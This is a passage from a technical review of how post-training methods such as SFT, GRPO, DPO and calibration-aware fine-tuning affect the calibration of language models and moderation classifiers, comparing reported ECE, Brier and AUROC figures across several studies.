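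Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) for models trained with RLHF or DPO. In its basic form, CFT is supervised fine-tuning on the letter of the correct answer, applied after preference training. They used 3,000 multiple-choice questions on general, medical and scientific subjects. On similar test questions, the ECE of four models fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose slightly. For every model, CFT gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling but a higher class-wise calibration error.

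Their theory divides models into two regimes at $\mathrm{ACC}^*$, the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. Models below this accuracy are in the calibratable regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while models above it are in the non-calibratable regime and must have an ECE above zero.

The second regime is hard to defend as a strict limit. We can adjust any model so that, whenever it chooses a given label, it reports how often each label is true after that choice. This calibrates the model without lowering its accuracy. B's reset to 0.85 is an example. If such adjusted models count, no model can be more accurate than $\mathrm{ACC}^*$. The regimes are better understood as describing what fine-tuning tends to produce.

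For the non-calibratable regime, Xiao and colleagues also train on the text of the questions and add a penalty that moves confidence towards the accuracy of its bin. This raised the accuracy of Tulu, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3.1, from 0.62 to 0.83, with an ECE of 0.090. The gain is surprisingly large for 3,000 questions. Accuracy on a separate science test rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, so overlap between the training and test questions may explain part of the larger gain.

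Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tested CFT against a new method called CALM, which nests one optimisation problem inside another (bilevel optimisation). The inner problem trains the model on log loss, with an adjustable scale and shift for each token's logit. The outer problem chooses those scales and shifts to make the predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible. The inner problem is meant to stop the model from becoming uncertain about everything. An exact solution would take far too much computation for a language model, so CALM approximates it with ordinary gradient steps.

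The two sets of results for Tulu conflict. The table gives ECE for the 2025 test of CFT and the 2026 test of CALM:

| Method | 2025, matching data | 2026, matching data | 2026, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.113 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| CFT | 0.024 | 0.241 | 0.171 |
| CALM | not tested | 0.175 | 0.105 |

CFT went from best to worst on matching data, while temperature scaling improved fivefold. The training settings differed, and training a supervised model for five passes over a few thousand questions can easily make it overconfident. It is therefore uncertain whether CFT works better than well-fitted temperature scaling.

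CALM did better on shifted data, where it had the lowest ECE on three of the four models. On Mistral-7B, it reduced ECE from 0.335 to 0.082, but accuracy also fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Tulu and Mistral varied considerably between random seeds. The outer objective uses no labels, but Jin and colleagues chose the training settings by ECE, which requires them. On matching data, scaling by a single temperature gave a lower ECE than CALM on all four models, so a developer with labelled examples from the intended task has little reason to prefer CALM for calibration.

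## Reinforcement and supervised training from the same starting model

Two studies from early 2026 each trained copies of one language model on the same examples, using SFT for one copy and reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward for another. In both studies, the SFT model was far better calibrated than the reinforcement-trained one. But reinforcement learning did not raise average calibration error in either study, because the starting models were already about as overconfident as their accuracy allowed. The studies are therefore good evidence that a 0/1 reward fails to correct overconfidence, but weaker evidence that it causes overconfidence.

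### The two experiments

Yaldiz and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 moderation examples and, separately, on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They also tested each model on a related dataset that it had not trained on. For the CommonsenseQA models this was OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and for the moderation models it was XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages:

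| Test set | Size | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, GRPO | ECE, start | ECE, SFT | ECE, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.5 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 29.9 | 7.4 | 24.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4B | 77.0 | 79.1 | 81.8 | 21.0 | 8.8 | 17.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8B | 80.5 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA (held out) | 1.7B | 78.8 | 79.2 | 86.2 | 19.0 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
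| OpenBookQA (held out) | 4B | 88.4 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 10.7 | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| OpenBookQA (held out) | 8B | 91.6 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Moderation | 1.7B | 82.2 | 83.7 | 87.8 | 16.2 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| Moderation | 4B | 74.1 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 24.3 | 5.3 | 11.0 |
| Moderation | 8B | 81.8 | 88.1 | 88.8 | 17.3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| XSTest (held out) | 1.7B | 74.9 | 76.0 | 79.8 | 23.0 | 11.9 | 20.2 |
| XSTest (held out) | 4B | 80.9 | 86.2 | 87.8 | 18.2 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
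| XSTest (held out) | 8B | 83.6 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in all 12 rows, and reinforcement learning with GRPO had the highest accuracy in 11. Higher accuracy can't explain SFT's better calibration. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, SFT raised accuracy by only 1.1 points but cut ECE by 22.5. SFT's calibration benefit carried over to the held-out sets, although the SFT models' ECE was 1.6 to 3.4 times as high on XSTest as on the moderation set. The difference between SFT and GRPO for the 8B model on OpenBookQA is too small to be meaningful on a test of 500 questions.

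GRPO involved far more training than SFT. SFT ran for five epochs on 500 examples, a total of 2,500 labelled examples counting repeats, whereas GRPO ran for 20 epochs with 32 sampled outputs per question, a total of 320,000 outputs. The GRPO objective had no KL penalty.

Xie and colleagues matched the training more closely. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with each of SFT, GRPO and DPO, on 35,000 examples from the seven tasks they had used to compare readouts. The four with fixed labels were yes/no reading questions, CommonsenseQA, news topics and sentence completion, and the other three used self-evaluation. AUROC is for right against wrong answers:

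| Training | Accuracy, all seven tasks | ECE, all seven | AUROC, all seven | Accuracy, four label tasks | ECE, four label tasks | AUROC, four label tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 82.0% | 0.165 | 0.795 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 88.7% | 0.022 | 0.857 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 85.5% | 0.139 | 0.778 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 87.5% | 0.120 | 0.791 |

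Neither study reports confidence intervals, but the gap in ECE between SFT and GRPO is large and has the same sign on every dataset, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why ECE fell after reinforcement learning

A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, so the ratio of the two shows how close a model is to that limit:

| Results | Start | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
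| Yaldiz and colleagues, range over 12 rows | 86–95% | 22–60% | 83–100% | not tested |
| Xie and colleagues, average of four label tasks | 91% | 20% | 96% | 95% |

By this measure, GRPO made the models slightly more overconfident in 11 of the 12 rows and on the average of the four label tasks. ECE fell only because the models made fewer mistakes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has a similar result for the confidence stated by the open model OLMo-2-7B-Instruct in its answers. After RLVR on questions that require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7% and ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38, so the ratio of ECE to error rate rose from about 94% to 99%. On other datasets, where accuracy rose by only three points, ECE stayed at 0.48.

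According to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3's own training ends with GRPO, so both experiments gave the model a second round of reinforcement learning.

GRPO fails to repair these models when they answer without a trace because a question provides no training signal if every sampled answer earns the same reward. Suppose a model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.999. GRPO samples eight answers, and 99.2% of the time all eight are that wrong label. They all earn 0, so none scores above the group's average and the model doesn't change. Under log loss, the same question produces one of the largest gradients in the dataset, because the true label has a probability near zero. On the yes/no reading questions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct began with an average confidence that rounded to 1.000 in nine of ten equal-mass bins. It could therefore learn very little from most of those questions under GRPO, including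 the ones it got wrong.

Xie and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which is so small that it barely limits the reward's effect in the two-label formula. A stronger penalty would not have helped calibration either, because it would have kept the model close to the overconfident model it started from.

### Where the reward's own effect is visible

Self-evaluation on trivia questions shows that reinforcement training can worsen calibration as well as fail to repair it. The reward was 1 when the model correctly judged whether its own answer was right, and 0 otherwise. By the earlier derivation, the probability of "Yes" should jump from 0 to 1 where accuracy passes 50%.

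Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten bins by the probability of "Yes". These are the neighbouring bins on either side of the jump, along with the same two bins for SFT, which has no jump:

| Training | Accuracy below the jump | Probability of "Yes" | Accuracy above the jump | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24% | 0.234 | 34% | 0.977 |
| GRPO | 44% | 0.011 | 67% | 0.959 |
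| DPO | 42% | 0.294 | 62% | 1.000 |
| SFT | 44% | 0.457 | 64% | 0.644 |

The starting model switched to "Yes" when only about a third of its answers were right, which is much too early. GRPO moved the switch to the point where about half were right, as predicted, and left the probabilities on both sides extreme. After SFT, the probability of "Yes" rose gradually instead of jumping, and roughly tracked accuracy.

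The average probability of "Yes" fell from 0.72 to 0.50 under GRPO, while accuracy stayed at 54%. The model went from overconfident to slightly underconfident on average, but its ECE was still 0.191 because it was far too sure of both "Yes" and "No". Calibration would have looked good if measured only by average confidence minus accuracy.

### Reasoning traces as a rival explanation

In the study by Yaldiz and colleagues, only the GRPO models reasoned before giving a label, so the traces could explain some of their overconfidence. On the four label tasks of Xie and colleagues, all the models answered directly and had the same readout. The GRPO model was still far more overconfident than the SFT model, with an ECE of 0.139 against 0.022, so the gap can occur without traces. How much the traces added to overconfidence in the Yaldiz study is unknown, because nobody has trained GRPO and SFT models,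 each with and without traces, from the same starting model.

Reasoning traces probably explain GRPO's advantage in accuracy. The GRPO models were about three points more accurate than the SFT models on average when only the GRPO models reasoned, but about three points less accurate on the label tasks when neither did.

### How much recalibration would recover

Yaldiz and colleagues also recalibrated their GRPO models on part of the moderation set. Isotonic regression lowered ECE on the rest from 10.7–12.2% to 4.1–4.9%, compared with 3.5–5.3% for the SFT models without correction. Platt scaling worked less well and left the 8B model's ECE unchanged at 10.68%, which suggests that the fit failed. On XSTest, the same isotonic corrections gave ECEs of 12.8%, 11.0% and 1.6% for the three sizes, against 11.9%, 8.3% and 6.8% for SFT.

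These results show that a few hundred labels can remove most of the ECE on similar data. Yaldiz and colleagues report no AUROC or proper score that would show whether the recalibrated probabilities are as useful as those from SFT.

Xie and colleagues' binned results suggest that the GRPO model's confidence still carried a good deal of information about which answers were right. On the yes/no reading questions, average confidence rounds to 1.000 in nine of the model's ten bins, but accuracy rises from 72% in the lowest of these nine to 99% in the highest. Differences as small as that between 0.9996 and 0.99999 still ranked the answers by how likely they were to be right, and temperature scaling could spread these values out again. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.819, close to the SFT model's 0.839.

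On news topics, by contrast, the GRPO model's accuracy climbs to 93% in the fourth bin, falls to 87% in the seventh and then rises to 99%. Its AUROC is 0.700, compared with 0.842 for SFT and 0.750 for the starting model. A single temperature is unlikely to close that gap, so the methods differ on this task partly in how much information their probabilities carry, not just in scale.

Xie and colleagues also tested the practical value of SFT with a system that answered trivia questions and looked up documents only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few confidence values lay between those thresholds. After SFT, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could choose almost any lookup rate. At similar rates, the two models gained about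 the same accuracy. The starting model gained 7.9 points from looking up 21.5% of questions, and the SFT model gained 8.3 points from looking up 19.4%. In this test, calibration mainly gave control over the lookup rate and only slightly improved the choice of questions to look up.

### SFT after reinforcement learning

Because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, the experiment also tested whether SFT can repair calibration afterward. SFT reduced average ECE by about four fifths and raised average accuracy by nearly four points, although accuracy on trivia questions without documents fell from 54.2% to 52.5%. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend a short stage of SFT after reinforcement learning.

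Fine-tuning on the reference solutions to grade-school mathematics problems lowered accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled from the model itself instead raised it to 94.6%. The self-evaluation examples included both correct and incorrect samples, because training only on correct ones would teach the model that the answer to "Is this answer correct?" is always "Yes".

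### Starting from a pretrained model

Testing whether preference or reward training damages calibration requires a well-calibrated starting model, and pretrained models are often well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best-known before-and-after comparison. Nakkiran and colleagues cite the report, along with earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, as evidence that RLHF often harms calibration on multiple-choice questions. Such a comparison includes all training after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

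Nakkiran and colleagues compared the pretrained Mistral-7B with a version that had SFT on demonstrations and a version that had DPO after SFT. As in their other tests, the questions were open-ended and confidence came from repeated sampling. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the pretrained and SFT models were both better calibrated. The two Qwen3 studies could not show this damage, which the formula for DPO predicts when the starting model is calibrated. But the result covers only one model family, and DPO does not train on a 0/1 reward.

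Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after post-training with RLHF. They scored uncertainty by how much 12 sampled answers differed in meaning. On trivia questions, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 87.5% for the pretrained model and 79.2% for the chat model. On a set of search queries, it was 77.8% and 68.1%. They call this calibration, but AUROC measures how well the uncertainty scores rank answers. The drop is still notable because a simple change of scale in the scores would not have changed the AUROC.

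About half of that loss came from sensitivity to wording. When Cox and colleagues spread the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question, the chat model's AUROC rose to 83.6% and 73.1%, while the pretrained model's hardly changed. A user of a prompted chat model could therefore recover some information by averaging over several prompts.

Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, has a public checkpoint after every stage, including RLVR. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, ran the 8-billion-parameter versions on 22,267 factual questions and counted answers with a confidence of at least 0.95:

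| Stage | Confident and right, share of all answers | Confident and wrong, share of all answers | Share right among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% |

Confident errors rose at every stage, including SFT. They increased nearly fourteenfold overall, which Huang and colleagues emphasise, and a large part of that increase came from the model being confident four times as often. The share of confident answers that were right fell more modestly. It fell least in the RLVR stage, which came last, when SFT and DPO had already changed the model.

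The reported confidence is an average per token, and the answers were about three tokens long. Three tokens at 0.95 each give a whole answer a probability of 0.86, so a model that is right 87% of the time is not clearly overconfident. The tables also conflict. In one, post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy by about 11 points, and in another it raises accuracy on the same questions by about 12. The direction of the changes is more trustworthy than their size.

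Prompts account for part of the difference in confident errors between released models. The pretrained Llama-3-8B gave 18 confident wrong answers. The chat version gave 637 with its normal chat format and 108 with the pretrained model's prompt. Comparing the models only in their usual formats would have made the whole increase seem to come from training.

### Exceptions

Post-training does not always leave a model overconfident about labels. GLM-4-9B, a post-trained chat model that Xie and colleagues tested without further training, had an ECE of 0.016 on sentence completion, 0.025 on CommonsenseQA, 0.037 on the yes/no reading questions and 0.086 on news topics. Its average ECE on these tasks was 27% of its error rate, close to the figure for SFT on Qwen3-4B. Its confidence in its own trivia answers was much less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.315 when it was given no documents. Whether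 a model has been post-trained is therefore a poor predictor of its calibration on a given task.

SFT does not always improve calibration. In Tulu 3, it quadrupled the number of confident errors. Tulu 3's SFT used about 940,000 general instructions and answers, whereas the SFT in the Qwen3 studies used labelled examples of the task being tested. Training with log loss gives no direct reason to expect a model to be calibrated on factual questions that its training data barely cover.

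*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports the broadest evidence that SFT does not consistently improve confidence scores. Across 216 combinations of six models, three generation tasks and 12 ways of computing confidence, SFT made the scores worse at ranking outputs by quality in 112 (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly).

This near-even split may be an artefact. Several of the 12 scores, such as average token entropy, measure uncertainty, so their signs should be reversed before the comparison. The printed results suggest that they were not. For one model on reading questions, the ranking score rose by 0.626 for average token probability and fell by 0.638 for average token entropy, though the two measure almost the same thing. On mathematics, the changes for that model were −0.467 and +0.467.

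Average token probability, taken alone, improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five failures were on grade-school mathematics. SFT therefore hurt less often than one would conclude from the headline count. Some of the smaller models also could not do the task before fine-tuning, so their scores from that stage are hard to interpret. Between the first and last epochs of SFT, only two of the 216 combinations became significantly worse.

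The ranking of the methods can reverse when a model reasons at length. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of mathematics problems in three ways: SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, GRPO with a 0/1 reward, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the stronger model's token probabilities. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were.

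Before any reasoning, the AUROC for separating solved from unsolved problems averaged 0.644 after distillation, 0.526 after SFT and 0.320 after GRPO. A value that far below 0.5 is still informative, because it means the GRPO model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Reversing its ranking would give 0.680, the best of the three, but a user would need labelled problems to discover that the ranking was backwards.

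When confidence was measured after reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence ranked its solutions better than the SFT model's did. Li and colleagues took a majority vote among many solutions, then repeated it with only the most confident tenth. Restricting the vote raised the GRPO model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. Much of the gain came from one competition with 30 problems, where the increase of 11 points amounts to three or four problems. The study measured only ranking, so it doesn't contradict the finding that GRPO leaves models overconfident. It does show that how a training method is judged can depend on when in the output confidence is measured.

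### Larger models and cleaner lineages

The experiments that trained a model both ways used models with at most 8 billion parameters. For larger models, the evidence comes from released versions. Nakkiran and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters. Among pretrained models that answered without reasoning, they found no relation between accuracy and calibration error. Among overconfident post-trained models, calibration error fell as accuracy rose, but only by about as much as it had to, because the error rate limits how large the calibration error can be.

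Qwen3-30B fits this pattern. Its average ECE on the four label tasks of Xie and colleagues was 0.120, lower than the 4B model's 0.165, but this was 88% of its error rate, compared with 91% for the smaller model. The larger model made fewer errors but assigned almost as high a probability to its wrong answers.

The open OLMo 3 models would allow a cleaner test of whether reinforcement learning damages calibration. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, that descend from one pretrained model. Some went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while others went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The study measures output diversity, not calibration. Comparing label probabilities from the pretrained model and the versions trained only with reinforcement learning, using the same prompt and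 readout, would show how reinforcement learning affects calibration without SFT or DPO.

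## Specialised classifiers and prompted general models

A classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples gives much better probabilities than the same model prompted for a label, as long as new cases resemble the training examples. Much of that advantage can disappear on unfamiliar data. These results come from supervised training. Nobody seems to have published an ECE, Brier score or log loss for released classifiers specialised by reinforcement learning.

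### Prompting and fine-tuning on five tasks

Estienne and colleagues compared the two uses of a model on film reviews, news topics, encyclopaedia articles, newsgroup posts and banking queries. They scored each label's full text, renormalised the scores over the label set, and then adapted the models in several ways. The table shows results for LLaMA 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and the largest training sets. A constant forecast at the base rates would have an error and a log loss of 1.

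| Task | Labels | Examples | Error, prompted | Error, SFT | Log loss, prompted | Log loss, recalibrated | Log loss, SFT | Log loss, SFT and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 512 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| News topics | 4 | 512 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 1.49 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Encyclopaedia | 14 | 896 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
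| Newsgroups | 20 | 1,280 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Banking | 77 | 2,464 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

A larger general model was not reliably better. When prompted, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters had a log loss of 0.32 on film reviews but 3.62 on banking queries. After supervised fine-tuning and temperature scaling, the two models had nearly the same log loss on banking queries, at 0.10 and 0.11.

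The prompts explain part of the gap. Only the film review prompt includes its labels, positive and negative. In the banking task, the prompted model had to identify the intent of the question without being given the 77 possible intents. It might have done considerably better with the full list.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved decisions more reliably than probabilities. Training on only 32 film reviews cut LLaMA's error from 0.54 to 0.18 but raised its log loss from 0.80 to 1.00, because the model had overfitted and assigned too much probability to its wrong answers. Stopping training early improved log loss on most tasks but usually reduced accuracy.

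Temperature scaling avoids this trade-off but needs examples held out from training. Estienne and colleagues therefore fine-tune on 70% of the examples and fit the temperature on the other 30%. They then start again from the original model, fine-tune it on all the examples, and apply that temperature.

The paper's figures contain an exception to its claim that this procedure gave the best results in every setting. With 32 film reviews, Qwen's log loss was 0.53 after the procedure, compared with 0.45 after SFT alone and 0.32 with prompting. The temperature came from about ten reviews. Because Qwen was wrong on only 5 or 6% of reviews, it had a better than even chance of making no mistakes on those ten, which would have made the fitted temperature unreliable.

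### Predicting likes in Luxembourg

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) studied a task with far more unavoidable uncertainty. A model is given between 3 and 72 of a person's past reactions to comments on the news site RTL.lu, where most of the comments are in Luxembourgish, and predicts whether that person liked or disliked another comment. The training set had 57,185 cases, and the test set had 13,759 cases from different people.

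| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, likes against dislikes | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.549 | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B, prompted | 49.1% | 0.613 | 0.281 | 0.165 |
| Ministral 3 3B, SFT | 70.9% | 0.760 | 0.188 | 0.0087 |
| Ministral 3 8B, prompted | 53.6% | 0.587 | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 8B, SFT | 75.8% | 0.825 | 0.162 | 0.0056 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 68.7% | not measured | not measured | not measured |

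The prompted 8B model averaged about 74% confidence but was right 54% of the time. After one epoch of SFT, its ECE was as low as this test could measure. A perfectly calibrated model with similar confidences would get an ECE of about 0.006 by chance, so the difference between 0.0056 and 0.0087 is no reason to prefer the larger model.

The study does not show that a small fine-tuned model is better calibrated than a large commercial one. Schwager and colleagues measured only the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model, because its standard interface did not give them token probabilities. They did not try the alternatives of estimating its label probabilities by repeated sampling or asking the model to state them.

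### Class balance and label meaning

One plausible advantage of a specialised classifier is that it learns how common each label is. In the RTL.lu data, 61% of the reactions were likes. A constant forecast of 0.61 would be right 61% of the time and have a Brier score of about 0.238, better than either prompted Ministral model. Replacing the prompted 8B model's probabilities with that constant would give about two fifths of SFT's improvement in Brier score. The rest required information about individual reactions, as the rise in AUROC from 0.587 to 0.825 confirms.

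Estienne and colleagues' results also support this explanation. For the prompted models, a correction that shifted each label's score separately worked much better than temperature alone. After SFT, the shifts brought no further benefit. But the film reviews and news topics were almost evenly divided among their labels, so unusual base rates were not the problem there. The prompted models were biased towards some label names, and SFT removed that bias too.

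A specialised classifier can also learn what its labels mean. The banking labels include "Verify my identity", "Why verify identity" and "Unable to verify identity", and a model can learn the boundaries between them only from examples. Recalibrating the prompted LLaMA model lowered its log loss on the banking queries from 2.24 to 0.48, but SFT lowered it to 0.13. The film review labels, by contrast, are "positive" and "negative", which have their ordinary meanings. With 512 labelled reviews, recalibrating the prompted Qwen model gave a log loss of 0.20, the same as SFT followed by temperature scaling. Recalibration may therefore be enough when the labels are familiar and the model is capable.

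### Moderation models on unfamiliar data

Companies and researchers have released many moderation models for chatbots, also called guard models. Most learned through supervised training on large datasets, but their probabilities are far less accurate on public tests than those of the fine-tuned Ministral models.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for users' prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for chatbots' responses, from MD-Judge. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including their own, and found average ECEs from 8.8% to 25.8%.

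OpenAI's moderation set and XSTest appear in both studies, and Yaldiz and colleagues used them in their comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning. The table gives the range of ECE across the models in each group:

| Models | OpenAI moderation set | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Six guard models, Liu, Huang and colleagues | 9.0–33.8% | 5.0–23.5% |
| 13 guard models, Lek and colleagues | 6.1–28.8% | 3.3–22.8% |
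| Three Qwen3 models, prompted | 16.2–24.3% | 15.5–23.0% |
| The same after SFT on 500 messages from the OpenAI set | 3.5–5.3% | 6.8–11.9% |
| The same after GRPO on those 500 messages | 10.7–12.2% | 12.2–20.2% |

On the OpenAI set, the released guard models were no better calibrated as a group than the prompted general models. Five hundred messages from the same source improved calibration more than a large training set from elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the studies used different prompts and readouts. For example, WildGuard's ECE on the OpenAI set is 33.8% in one study and 20.6% in the other.

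These models are less well calibrated on new data partly because the meaning of "unsafe" changes. Each developer has its own list of forbidden content, and a guard model that applies its developer's list correctly will look overconfident on a dataset labelled with a different list. The share of unsafe messages also changes. Lek and colleagues include a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are all harmless, and Qwen3Guard-8B had an ECE of 23.5% on it. Even a model calibrated on ordinary traffic would have a positive ECE on such a set, because none of the prompts it gave a 0.3 probability of being unsafe would be unsafe.

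A single correction does not fix all of this miscalibration. Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. This changed the average ECE for prompts by no more than 2.2 percentage points for any model.

They also examined how calibration varied with the chatbot that wrote the response, and suggest that guard models generalise poorly when their training responses all come from one chatbot. The ECE figures don't clearly support this. WildGuard was trained on responses from several chatbots, but its ECE still ranged from 9.2% to 37.3%. Aegis-Guard-Defensive was trained on responses from one chatbot, and its ECE varied less, from 22.2% to 40.8%, though its calibration was worse on average. Some groups were small, so chance may account for part of the variation.

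Some of the miscalibration is underconfidence. On prompts designed to defeat safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 score implies an error rate of at most about 13%, and overconfidence alone cannot raise ECE above the error rate. If both figures are right, WildGuard must have been substantially underconfident on many of those prompts.

Lek and colleagues offer better evidence that narrow training causes problems. They paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and asked each model to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard labelled the response unsafe 42 percentage points more often, and WildGuard 31 points more often. These models had apparently learned to treat a suspicious prompt as evidence that any response to it is unsafe.

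LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, calculates its label probability differently. It hides parts of the message and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the message is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the logit. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE (8.8%), Brier score (0.085) and log loss (0.33). Lek and colleagues did not report calibration for the same model when it predicted a label token, so the improvement may come from its training data or starting model. The formula also assumes that half of all messages are unsafe. If only 10% are, subtracting $\log 9$ (about 2.2) from the logit corrects for the difference.

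Llama Guard 4 had an unremarkable average Brier score of 0.127, but its log loss of 1.69 was more than twice that of a constant forecast of 0.5. This suggests that it made a few extremely confident mistakes.

### Specialised classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Several moderation models now learn from a reward for the correct label. *RSafe* (2025) describes a model that reasons about a message before judging it, and its final reward is based only on the true label. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports experiments with a similar reward, but the final model uses only SFT, which was chosen for speed and simplicity.

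No study seems to have compared a released model of this kind with a supervised guard model and a prompted general model by scoring their probabilities on the same messages. The closest comparison is in the last row of the table above, which describes the small experimental classifiers of Yaldiz and colleagues.

Indirect evidence suggests that the released models would be overconfident. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta trained classifiers with GRPO for three of the company's moderation tasks. Their reward combined label correctness with scores for format, length and quality of reasoning, and they used no KL penalty. GRPO on a few hundred examples often matched SFT on tens of thousands, which makes it attractive where expert labels are scarce. But the label probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, as they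 did in the Qwen3 models that reasoned first.

Liu, Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, averaging over several traces, moved some probabilities towards the middle and raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05 on one task, with most of the gain coming from the first four traces. The second had the model make a first decision, answer some narrower questions about the message and then decide again. This raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59 on another task. They call the resulting probabilities better calibrated, but recall at a fixed precision, like AUROC, measures only ranking.

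*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared GuardReasoner-VL, a text-and-image model trained partly with reinforcement learning, with ResponseGuard, a supervised classifier that gives a label without reasoning. ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Na gives no ECE for GuardReasoner-VL but reports that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. For a model that certain, ECE is almost equal to the error rate. ResponseGuard's error rate was 17.2%, and the two models had similar F1 scores on chatbots' responses, so GuardReasoner-VL's ECE was probably near 17%.

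Averaging over traces would not improve GuardReasoner-VL's calibration much. Na sampled several traces for each message and found that two of them led to the same verdict 97.5% of the time for text and 92.2% for images. If a share $q$ of the traces ends in "unsafe", two traces agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is never more than the larger of $q$ and $1-q$, the model's confidence after averaging. Its mean confidence on text would therefore be at least 97.5%. ResponseGuard was right on 84.7% of text cases, and if GuardReasoner-VL is about as accurate, it would still be overconfident by more than ten percentage points.

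The two models also differ in their starting models and in whether they reason, so reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), an earlier study of text-only guard models, also found that reasoning was associated with polarised confidence and low recall at strict false-alarm limits. Those reasoning models were trained with SFT, in some cases followed by a form of DPO, and not with a 0/1 reward. The reasoning trace alone may therefore be enough to push the final label token's probability to an extreme.

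## Reinforcement learning that keeps probabilities calibrated

The reinforcement-trained moderation models in the last section were not rewarded for accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for the probability it reports, and if the reward is a proper score, the best policy is to report the true probability. The choice of algorithm still matters, because a standard step in GRPO can cancel the effect of a proper score.

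### Rewarding the probability itself

Suppose the moderation model writes a number $q$, its probability that the message is unsafe, instead of a label. Its reward is $\log q$ if the message is unsafe and $\log(1-q)$ if it is safe. This reward is log loss with the sign reversed, so its average over a group of messages that the model cannot tell apart is highest when $q$ equals $\eta$, the share of those messages that is unsafe. A Brier reward, $-(q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for an unsafe message and 0 for a safe one, has the same optimum.

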